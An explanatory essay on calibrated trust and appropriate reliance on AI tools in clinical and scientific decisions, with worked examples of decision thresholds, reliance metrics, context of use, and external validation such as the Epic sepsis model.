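# Calibrated confidence as a working definition of trust in AI for scientific and clinical decisions

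## What it means to trust an AI system within limits

Calibrated confidence is an account of what it takes to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system well. A user meets this standard when their confidence in the system's output for a stated task matches how often such outputs are right, and when they act on the output in a way that suits how serious a mistake would be. The account grew out of research on pilots, process-plant operators and other people who work with automatic equipment. Researchers in medicine and computing have since applied it to AI, where they worry about users who accept everything a system produces and users who reject all of it.

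A radiologist reads chest X-rays with software that flags possible lung tumours. She could go wrong by accepting every flag and ordering further tests, or by ignoring every flag. Neither policy requires her to know anything about the software, which is probably part of the appeal when she is busy. Accepting every output also means treating the absence of a flag as an all-clear, so she would stop searching for tumours herself.

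Or the radiologist could weigh the software's flag by what she knows of its performance on similar scans. Perhaps its flags have usually been right for her hospital's patients, but this patient had a lobe of a lung removed some years ago, and the software's training data included no such images. The flag then deserves less weight than the same flag on an ordinary chest scan, even if the software displays the same certainty for both. Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision making) describes a similar case, in which the software detects that the image is unlike its training data and alerts the user. Without such an alert, the radiologist has to notice the mismatch herself.

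### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A user relies on an AI system when she lets its output change or settle a decision. Trust is an attitude, her willingness to rely on the system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and its makers, and means performing as claimed for the stated task and conditions. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of experiments on user trust, that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. The two can differ, since some people will distrust even an excellent model and people often trust a poor one.

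Trust also differs from reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that someone may think little of a tool and still have to use it. A junior doctor could easily be in that position at a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night. The same paper identifies a problem with measuring reliance by how often users accept advice. If a radiologist has already spotted a tumour when an AI flags it, her agreement does not show whether she relied on the AI.

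Most of this literature borrows its idea of trust from a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Risk is essential here, since a user with nothing to lose has no need of trust. (Some philosophers deny that an attitude of this kind towards a machine is trust at all.)

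People use "confidence" for three different things. The first is the system's stated confidence in its own output, such as the "high probability" a pneumonia detector prints beside a diagnosis. It is well calibrated if predictions given 80% confidence turn out to be correct about 80% of the time. The second is the radiologist's confidence in the system on a particular scan, meaning her degree of belief that its flag is right. The third is her confidence in the reading she would give without the software.

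A radiologist who sees "90%" on the screen and therefore becomes 90% sure has adopted the system's stated confidence as her own. That is reasonable only if somebody has checked the software's percentages against outcomes in patients like hers. Visser and colleagues cite 1994 work by Lee and Moray in which operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two clinicians with the same opinion of a tool can therefore use it quite differently if their self-confidence differs. Consistent with this, Health Education England reports that specialists tend to question AI output more than generalists and junior colleagues do. Whether the specialists are right to do so depends on how good they are without the tool, and self-confidence can be misplaced as easily as confidence in software.

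### From automation to AI

The first study to centre explicitly on trust in automation appeared in 1987, according to Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. In it Muir proposed a model for calibrating how far people rely on decision aids. Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, supplied the vocabulary that the field still uses. By "use" they meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. They also named the ways it goes wrong:

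- Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. A radiologist misuses detection software when she lets its marks replace her own search of the image.
- Disuse is neglect or underuse. Doctors who click past every drug-interaction warning, because most of the warnings are irrelevant, will also click past the one that matters.
- Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people working with it. A hospital would commit it by installing triage software and leaving the staff to handle whatever the software cannot.

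Later writers often describe misuse in terms of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, and disuse in terms of algorithm aversion, the rejection of such advice despite evidence that it works.

Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse of automation to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who had ignored how rare the condition they wanted to detect was. Explaining this requires a few statistical terms that also recur in the evidence on medical AI.

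Ground truth is the best available answer to what was really the case, and testers score the tool against it. For a suspected tumour, it might be a biopsy result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all people examined who have the condition.

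A hypothetical tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. In a screening programme of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a tumour, it flags 9 of the 10 and also 99 of the 990 people without one, so only one flag in twelve is right. In a specialist clinic, where 300 of every 1,000 patients have a tumour, the same tool flags 270 of the 300 and 70 others if its sensitivity and specificity hold, so about four flags in five are right. A radiologist who learned in the clinic how much to trust the tool's flags would therefore trust them too much in screening, and would make the opposite mistake if they had learned in screening and moved to the clinic.

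Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), turned the concern with misuse and disuse into a theory of trust. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they argued that it guides reliance where a system is too complex for its operator to understand fully. Their cautionary cases came from transport and industry. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers, which cost the mills part of the benefit. To describe how trust can fail to fit a system, Lee and See used three terms:

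- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A radiologist who expects tumour software to catch nearly everything, when it misses a quarter of tumours, has too much trust in it.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A radiologist has poor resolution if she feels much the same about a tool that errs on one scan in fifty and a tool that errs on one in five.
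- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. She might trust a package to find collapsed lungs and doubt it on small nodules (functional specificity), or trust it less in the week after the hospital changes its X-ray machines (temporal specificity).

Specificity in this sense is unrelated to the specificity of a diagnostic test. "Calibration" also has two uses, one for a person's trust and one for a system's stated percentages, and either can be well calibrated without the other.

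Calibration alone is a fairly weak achievement. If a tool's flags are right 80% of the time and a radiologist has 80% confidence in each one, her trust is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her find the 20% that are wrong. For that she needs discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Telling users to trust less is a poor substitute. Visser and colleagues observe that lower trust reduces reliance on good and bad outputs alike, when the aim is to reduce it only where relying on the AI would be a mistake. They suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude from trust, so that a user can expect real help from a tool and still watch it for faults, but they concede that few researchers have tested the idea. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on people who look for health information, adds the concern that lowering trust could drive users to avoid a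 tool altogether.

The source of trust also matters. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the automation literature counts trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a persuasive salesman talks a radiologist into the right level of trust, her trust is well calibrated by luck, and she has no reason to revise it when an update makes the software worse.

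### Why the NHS report gave up the word "trust"

In May 2022, two National Health Service (NHS) bodies in England, NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, published *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which brought this thinking into hospital practice. The report drew on a literature review and interviews with healthcare workers, developers, regulators and academics. It found that people used "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably and often named more trust in AI as a goal in itself.

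The report's summary, *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, rejects that goal by replacing "trust" with "confidence". It treats trust as typically binary, in that one either trusts a product or does not. Confidence can take any value and can vary with circumstances, so the term allows for low confidence sometimes being correct.

*A framework for understanding confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)*, another part of the report's summary, then separates confidence in a product from confidence in a single output. Regulation, testing and careful installation can establish that a product is trustworthy, and at this level more confidence is good. A clinician facing one patient must decide how much confidence a particular output deserves. Even when the product is sound, high confidence may be wrong here because the output contradicts strong clinical evidence or because the case is unusual.

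One of the report's examples concerns software that estimates a patient's risk of prostate cancer from scans and background information. It gives a high estimate for a patient whose risk seemed lower to the clinician. The patient takes an uncommon medicine that may change how the prostate looks on a scan. The clinician is right to give this score less weight and assess the images herself, and she can do so without thinking any worse of the software. Interviewees suggested treating AI output like a report from an outside specialist who has seen some of the relevant information but not all of it. Doctors already know how to discount a colleague's opinion when they know something the colleague didn't.

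The claim that trust is binary is the weakest part of the argument. Eighteen years earlier, Lee and See had treated trust as a matter of degree, plotting it against capability on a graph with a diagonal line showing where the two match. The NHS report uses nearly the same graph but labels the axis "confidence". A reader could keep the word "trust" and lose little. The distinction between a product and a single output is more useful, because people can easily mistake a regulator's or hospital's approval of a device for approval of everything it produces.

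*Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of how researchers conceive of trust in healthcare AI, is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that talk of overtrust and undertrust implies a universal standard for how much people should trust AI systems. This criticism seems fair when applied to general attitudes to AI, since nobody can say how much trust in "medical AI" is right. It applies less well to a tool that flags tumours, because a biopsy can later prove each flag right or wrong. The standard for trusting that tool is its record on the kind of scan being read, so it differs from one kind of scan to another.

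### The working definition as four questions

For a person with an AI output in front of them, the definition comes down to four questions:

1. For which task?
2. How likely is the output to be right?
3. What follows if it is wrong?
4. Who decides?

The first question is what the confidence is about. Judging whether software is any good requires knowing the task, the patients and the kind of image. Naming the task matters even more for a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, so there is no single task to test it on. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a 2026 experiment, describes a user with calibrated trust as one who sees the chatbot as possibly useful for light support but unfit for diagnosis, psychotherapy or a crisis.

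Answering the second question requires ground truth about how often the system's outputs were right. The radiologist can eventually get this for flags like this one, but somebody who asks a language model about a symptom usually cannot, and lacks the medical knowledge to check the reply. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* suggests that the real decision for such a person may be whether to bring the question to a language model in the first place. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) finds that work on decision aids mostly explains how users come to trust a system and offers less guidance on whether a specific recommendation deserves reliance.

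The third question involves the stakes of the decision. A false flag on a chest X-ray may mean another scan and an anxious week for the patient, while a missed tumour may delay treatment by months. Because a miss is so much more harmful, the radiologist can sensibly order a further scan on a flag that she thinks is probably wrong. Her decision threshold is the probability at which acting becomes better than waiting, and it falls as the harm of a miss grows.

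The last question is what role the hospital gives the software. If the radiologist reads the scan and then consults the flag, the software has a second-opinion role, and she can catch its errors before they affect the patient. If the software sorts the scans and no human looks at those it clears, it has an authority role. Health Education England classes this kind of triage as autonomous and high-risk. The software might be equally accurate in both roles, but in the second, a tumour it misses goes undetected unless something outside the reading room happens to catch it.

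## How much reliance is warranted by accuracy, stakes and the cost of checking

A radiologist can work out whether to act on an AI's flag once she knows how likely it is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Because one mistake can be much worse than the other, she should act on some flags that are probably false and sometimes overrule an AI that is probably right.

### The decision threshold

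Let p be the probability that the patient has a tumour, given the flag and whatever else the radiologist knows. The radiologist can act on a patient who has no tumour (a false positive, with cost C_FP) or fail to act on a patient who has one (a false negative, with cost C_FN). Both costs must be in the same unit, which can be money, months of life or anything else.

If she acts, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she doesn't, it is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

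p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Doctors often write it in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

The AI's accuracy does not appear in the threshold. It matters only through p, which for a flagged patient is

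p = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The hypothetical tool described earlier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so p is 8.3% where 1% of patients have a tumour and 79% where 30% do.

Suppose the radiologist works in the screening programme, where prevalence is 1%, and is deciding whether to order a further scan. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering a needless scan, her threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A flag that is right 8.3% of the time justifies the scan, even though eleven flags in twelve are false. If she is instead deciding whether to operate, and a needless operation would be as bad as a missed tumour, the threshold is 50%. A flag that is right 8.3% of the time is then far too unreliable to justify operating.

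The table gives the total cost for 1,000 patients under three policies, counting each needless scan or operation as 1.

| Decision | Act on nobody | Act on everybody | Act on flagged patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, further scan (a miss costs 20) | 200 | 990 | 119 |
| Screening, operation (a miss costs 1) | 10 | 990 | 100 |
| Specialist clinic, further scan (a miss costs 20) | 6,000 | 700 | 670 |
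| Specialist clinic, operation (a miss costs 1) | 300 | 700 | 100 |

No surgeon would operate on a screening flag alone. The second row shows that ignoring every flag leads to a tenth of the loss that operating on all of them would. Rejecting every output is therefore the right policy for this decision, although it is usually a failure.

In the third row, a patient in the specialist clinic already has a 30% chance of a tumour before the tool has run, so everyone there warrants a further scan. The tool can change that decision only by clearing a patient. Of the 660 patients it doesn't flag, 30 (4.5%) have a tumour, which is just under the threshold. If a miss were 25 times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold would drop to 3.8%, and the radiologist should scan everyone whatever the tool's output. The tool would then be no use to her for this decision, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

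The ratio of 20 is a value judgement, and a patient and a hospital may well disagree about it, but a rough figure is often enough. With eleven false flags for each true one, a further scan is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than eleven times as bad as a needless scan, so the radiologist needn't decide whether it is 15 or 40 times as bad.

Getting p right may be the harder part. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that physicians have mistaken a mammogram's sensitivity, or the difference between its sensitivity and specificity, for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. In the paper's example, the sensitivity is 80% and the chance of cancer is only about 7%. A doctor who takes 80% for the chance of cancer will think it exceeds even a 50% threshold.

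An AI can also learn the wrong base rate. A tool trained on patients from a dengue outbreak may keep diagnosing dengue after the outbreak ends. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, using one model trained on balanced data and another trained on too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at matching their reliance to the second model's performance. This was a small online study of lay people, so it is weak evidence about clinicians.

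### When to check

Someone deciding whether to act can usually find out more first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease that determine when a physician should do so. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two.

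Suppose a missed tumour and a needless operation each cause 100 units of harm, and a biopsy causes 5 through risk and discomfort but always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the patient has a tumour, dismissing a flag has an expected harm of 100 × p and operating has an expected harm of 100 × (1 − p). The biopsy is the best choice when p is between 5% and 95%, which covers the flags in both settings. If the biopsy gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, for patients with and without tumours alike, the range shrinks to between 10% and 90%. The screening flag, at 8.3%, then falls outside it, and the radiologist does better to dismiss the flag.

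The same reasoning gives a rule for checking any AI output that a user would otherwise accept. Verify it when

chance of error × loss if wrong > cost of the check.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model for a drug dose. Such answers are wrong 2% of the time, a wrong dose does £5,000 worth of harm on average, and looking the dose up takes £5 worth of her time. The expected loss from not checking is £100, so she should look it up. The same model also summarises her meetings. One summary in ten contains a mistake, a mistake costs about £20 to sort out, and comparing a summary with the recording costs £15. The expected loss from not checking is £2, so she should use the summary without checking it. She should check the dose and not the summary, even though the model is five times as likely to be wrong about the meeting. The error rate for doses would have to fall below one in 1,000 before looking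 them up was no longer worthwhile.

This version of the rule assumes that the check catches every error. If the doctor only glances at the dose and would spot a quarter of the wrong ones, the glance saves £25 rather than £100. The chance of error also has to be specific to this output, because an average of 2% might hide a much higher rate for children's doses. Designers can make checking cheaper, and therefore worthwhile more often, without improving the model, for example by linking to the right page of the formulary.

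People do seem to weigh effort against stakes, at least roughly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, reports that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, and that they are more careless when judging the sentiment of a tweet.

A user who follows the checking rule will let some errors through. If the doctor accepts 50 summaries and five turn out to contain mistakes, she has not necessarily relied on the model too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it was the better choice given what was known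 beforehand. Only the strategy-graded standard is fair to a person who has to decide without knowing the answer.

### Why matching reliance to accuracy fails

Readers can easily misread "calibrated trust" to mean that if an AI is right 70% of the time, people should follow its advice about 70% of the time. A small example shows how serious this mistake can be.

The radiologist and the AI disagree about 100 scans. Each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, so one of them must be right each time. The AI is right in 70 cases and the radiologist in 30, but she can't tell which are which. If she follows the AI in a random 70, she can expect it to be right in 49 of them. In the 30 where she keeps to her own view, she can expect to be right in 9. That makes 58 correct answers, compared with 70 if she always follows the AI.

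Each case in which she follows the AI instead of her own judgement adds 0.4 of a correct answer on average, so she does best by following it in all 100. Her 70% confidence was perfectly calibrated, but she followed the AI in only 70% of cases to match it, a mistake psychologists call probability matching. If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it are equally bad, the threshold for following it is 50%, so at 70% confidence she should follow it every time.

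Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, state the general rule that a person who can't tell an AI's errors from its correct answers should always follow it if it performs better than she does on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. Following it only in some cases helps only if she has some idea when it is right.

The benefit of following an AI selectively depends on how well the person can tell when it is right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that gets seven of ten decisions right and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The seven they accept need not be the seven that are correct. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. If she follows the AI in 70 cases, she could get anywhere from 40 to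 100 correct answers, depending on which cases she picks. Always following the AI would give her 70, so to do better, she needs it to be right in more than 55 of the 70 cases where she follows it.

When some errors are more harmful than others, always following the AI gives the highest number of correct answers but may still do the most harm. Suppose that in 50 of the disagreements the AI flags a tumour that the radiologist doesn't see, and in the other 50 she suspects a tumour and the AI shows nothing. The AI is right in 35 of each. A missed tumour again counts as 20 times as harmful as a needless scan. If she always follows the AI, she orders 15 needless scans and misses 15 tumours, for a total harm of 315. If she orders a scan for all 100 patients, she orders 50 needless scans and misses no tumours, for a total harm of 50, but her correct answers drop from 70 to 50. She also overrules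 the AI in 50 cases where she correctly believes it is probably right, because a 30% chance of a tumour is far above her threshold for ordering a scan.

### Measuring whether people follow the right outputs

Researchers who want to know whether people rely on AI well have to find out which outputs they follow. The usual method is to have each participant answer alone, then show the AI's advice, then let the participant revise the answer. Schemmer and colleagues built two rates on this procedure:

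- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. To calculate it, divide the number of correct switches by the number of cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Here the divisor is the number of cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

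Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both. The radiologist who follows a random 70% of the AI's answers scores 0.7 on AI reliance and 0.3 on self-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues also state that a person's overrides improve on the AI alone only if the errors she corrects outnumber the correct answers she rejects. The random follower corrects 0.3 × 30 = 9 errors and rejects 0.3 × 70 = 21 correct answers, which lowers the number of correct decisions by 12, from the AI's 70 to 58.

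They tested the measures on 199 online participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw which words had most influenced it. AI reliance was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, while self-reliance was 71.9% and 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because simply following it more often would also have lowered self-reliance significantly.

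That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Self-reliance fell slightly, and with standard errors of about three percentage points on each figure, the study could easily have missed a real drop. Participants were also barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they knew little that would help them catch the AI's mistakes.

Other experiments have found a trade-off between switching to correct advice and keeping one's own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people shown explanations based on features of the case. They also gave up their own correct answers more often than people shown no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that draws on several types of input, explanations raised the overall score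 for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made people follow the AI more, and the increase did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than not, following it more will raise people's scores even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

About half of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use Schemmer's approach. Each rate in this approach gives every mistake the same weight, a limitation that matters in medicine because a missed tumour counts no more than a needless scan.

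Guo and colleagues instead measure reliance by its payoff, so a researcher can count a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Their method also separates two ways of losing payoff. For example, suppose that 20 of the 100 disagreements concern patients who have had lung surgery. The AI is right in 6 of these and the radiologist in 14. In the other 80, the AI is right in 64 and the radiologist in 16. Each correct answer is worth one point.

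- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. For the radiologist who follows it in a random 70, this is 70%.
- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and never following it. Always following it scores 70.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information in each case. She would follow the AI except after lung surgery and score 64 + 14 = 78, with a reliance level of 80%.
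- *Reliance loss* is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if she picks the best cases in which to follow it. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 70 times would choose 70 of the non-surgical cases and score 72. The reliance loss is therefore 78 − 72 = 6 points.
- *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. The radiologist scored 58 when the best score at her reliance level was 72, so this loss is 14 points.

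Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 8 points here, to compare experiments with different payoffs. If the radiologist raised her reliance level to the ideal 80% but kept choosing at random, her reliance loss would disappear, but she would still score only 62, which is 8 points worse than always following the AI.

The method also clears up a contradiction in earlier research. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet studies of the errors find that people lost most by accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much. The person who follows the AI in 70 randomly chosen cases shows both patterns. Half of her 42 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, but she would still make fewer mistakes if she accepted more of the AI's advice.

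Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. The most telling result came from one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but correcting this reliance loss would have gained them very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which is called discrimination loss. In a second experiment, on hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy left about the same reliance loss as highlighting words did, but a smaller discrimination loss. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal reliance level but were slightly worse at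 choosing when to follow the AI.

The size of these losses depends on what the ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard to estimate. The main calculation assumes someone could have predicted the outcomes in the data from the case, which sets the benchmark too high and probably inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. They also admit that in practice, reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

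### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than recording what they do with it. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues did both. Participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 in the group that saw only the verdict and 4.40 in the group that also saw highlighted words. People who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice about nine percentage points more often, a difference the questionnaire did not reflect.

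In that study, participants who reported more trust were more likely to adopt the AI's correct answers, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers for its wrong ones. The effects were small but consistent with the warning by Visser and colleagues that a general change in trust affects reliance on both good and bad outputs.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system. A hospital that tried to raise its trust scores could therefore discourage the people who check the evidence.

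The link between reported trust and reliance may be weakest after something has gone wrong, when it matters most. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, finds that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently change to match. It also notes that few studies have measured what people do after a system's performance gets worse.

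One problem with trust questionnaires is that they usually cover the system as a whole. A radiologist who rightly trusts the software on ordinary scans and distrusts it after lung surgery might give it the same 5 out of 7 as a colleague who makes no such distinction. Even a question about a single output would measure only her confidence in it, and she might still use the wrong threshold for acting on that confidence.

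Measuring behaviour has drawbacks too. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task, since they may become attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this reduced reliance on the AI in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision first, so they study people who see the case and the advice together. This is closer to ordinary use, but it makes it harder to tell whether someone followed the AI or independently agreed with it. 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* tested novices, many on tasks that had little to do with what they knew. A hospital could get more relevant figures by having its radiologists record their own readings of a sample of scans before seeing the software's output, and later comparing both with the biopsy results.

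## Setting the limits with evidence that a system works for a particular task

The rules for reliance all need an error rate, and an error rate describes only the kind of patient it was measured on. Software that correctly reads 90% of X-rays of patients who can stand may do much worse on patients lying in intensive care. Before a radiologist uses the 90% figure, she needs a statement of which patients it applies to and some evidence that it holds for them.

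Regulators use the term "context of use" for a model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the term in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on AI in drug development. The FDA defines a model's "credibility" as trust in its performance for one context of use, based on evidence collected for that purpose, so a model can be credible only for a particular use.

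### A specimen context of use

A hospital might write the following for a hypothetical tool that looks for lung tumours.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this chest X-ray show a possible lung tumour at least 1 cm across? |
| Population | Outpatients aged 40 or over, referred by a family doctor |
| Inputs | One frontal image of a standing patient, from either of the hospital's two current X-ray machines |
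| Output | A flag with an outline of the suspicious area, or no flag |
| Permitted action | The radiologist reads the image first and then opens the output. She may order a further scan because of a flag. She may not clear a patient because there is no flag. |
| Excluded cases | Images taken in bed; patients with previous lung surgery or known lung cancer |
| Review triggers | A new software version, a new X-ray machine or a new referral policy; a month in which the tool flags fewer than 7% or more than 15% of images; any tumour that the tool missed and that later came to light |

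Even with the same software, the evidence a hospital needs depends largely on what it allows radiologists to do with the results. If a flag can only lead to a further scan, the hospital mainly needs to know how many flags are false. If radiologists could skip every image without a flag, the hospital would need to know how many of those images contain a tumour. Missed tumours are much rarer than false flags, so measuring how often they occur takes far more patients.

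An exclusion means that nobody has shown how often the tool is right about the excluded patients. The tool may still be right about them, but the radiologist has no error rate to put into her calculation and should rely on her own reading.

### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test to run uses held-out data, images that a developer sets aside before training and then uses to score the finished model. A good score shows that the model can handle images it hasn't seen. But those images usually come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images, so if the model has learned to rely on a local quirk, such as a marker that one clinic puts on its films, the quirk will raise its test score too. Developers can also make the test unreliable by repeating it with new versions until one passes. The FDA draft distinguishes the "tuning" data that developers use to compare versions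 from the data for the later test.

External validation repeats the test on patients from somewhere else. The best-known disappointment at this stage is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic supplied with its patient-record software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a patient who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

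These results concern the original model, which Epic revised in 2022. Epic advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it, as the news outlet STAT reported at the time. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a 2024 paper by another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, helps explain how the original could look better than it was. Its ranking was right 87% of the time on data from the whole hospital stay, but 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions probably reflected their suspicions. The model was hardly better than guessing for the use that mattered most, which was warning of sepsis before anyone had noticed it. Neither study covers the revised version,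 which a hospital would have to test for itself.

The hospital can test the software with a silent trial, in which it runs on the hospital's current patients but nobody treating them sees the output. The trial shows whether the data reach the software correctly, how often it raises a flag, and how accurate it is on this year's patients. It doesn't measure how radiologists will respond to the flags. It can also include too few patients with tumours to estimate sensitivity precisely. If 1,000 patients include 10 with a tumour and the software finds 9 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

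Only a prospective trial in which clinicians see a system's output can show whether they make better decisions with it, and a randomised trial gives the fairest comparison. Such a trial is necessary if, as Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI*, most systems with high accuracy on past data have not brought equivalent benefits in prospective use. They attribute the gap mainly to people and organisations rather than to the technology. Their paper is a conceptual review of 52 publications, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular figure. However, a trial tests one version of a system, often with unusually motivated staff, and few trials are large enough to detect a rare harm.

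After deployment the hospital has to keep measuring the tool's performance, because patients, equipment and referral habits change. The FDA draft uses the term "data drift" for new inputs that differ from a model's training data. The hospital can see a change in the monthly flag rate at once, but a missed tumour may take a year or more to be discovered. Using the tool also makes its sensitivity look higher than it is, because radiologists order further scans for flagged patients and so find tumours among them, while tumours among other patients go uncounted for longer. Having a second radiologist reread a random sample of unflagged images would correct some of this bias.

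### The edge of the tested population and the next version

A model can do badly on unusual patients with little effect on its average accuracy. Suppose a tool is right on 1,900 of 2,000 test images, or 95%. If 40 of the images show patients who have had lung surgery and the tool is right on only 24 of those, its accuracy on them is 60%. Excluding those 40 images would raise its overall accuracy only to 95.7%.

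Performance tends to fall on unusual cases because training rewards a model for fitting the cases most common in its training data. A model trained on few images of lungs after surgery applies what it learned from ordinary lungs, and may classify a surgical scar as a tumour. Testing it on more images of ordinary lungs would not reveal the problem, so the hospital has to collect images of the unusual cases or exclude those cases from the context of use.

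An update can make a tool more accurate overall and still introduce errors that its users don't expect. Suppose version 3 of a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images and version 4 is wrong on only 40, but version 3 got 25 of those 40 right. A radiologist who has spent two years learning where version 3 goes wrong will rely on that experience and wrongly trust version 4 on those 25 images. The hospital should repeat the silent trial after the update and tell her what has changed.

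A hospital may not hear of an update to a tool built on a language model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such a device can change through its underlying model, prompts, guardrails or user interface, and that another company often owns the underlying model. It would help to have a contract that requires notice of changes and a fixed set of test questions that the hospital puts to the tool every week.

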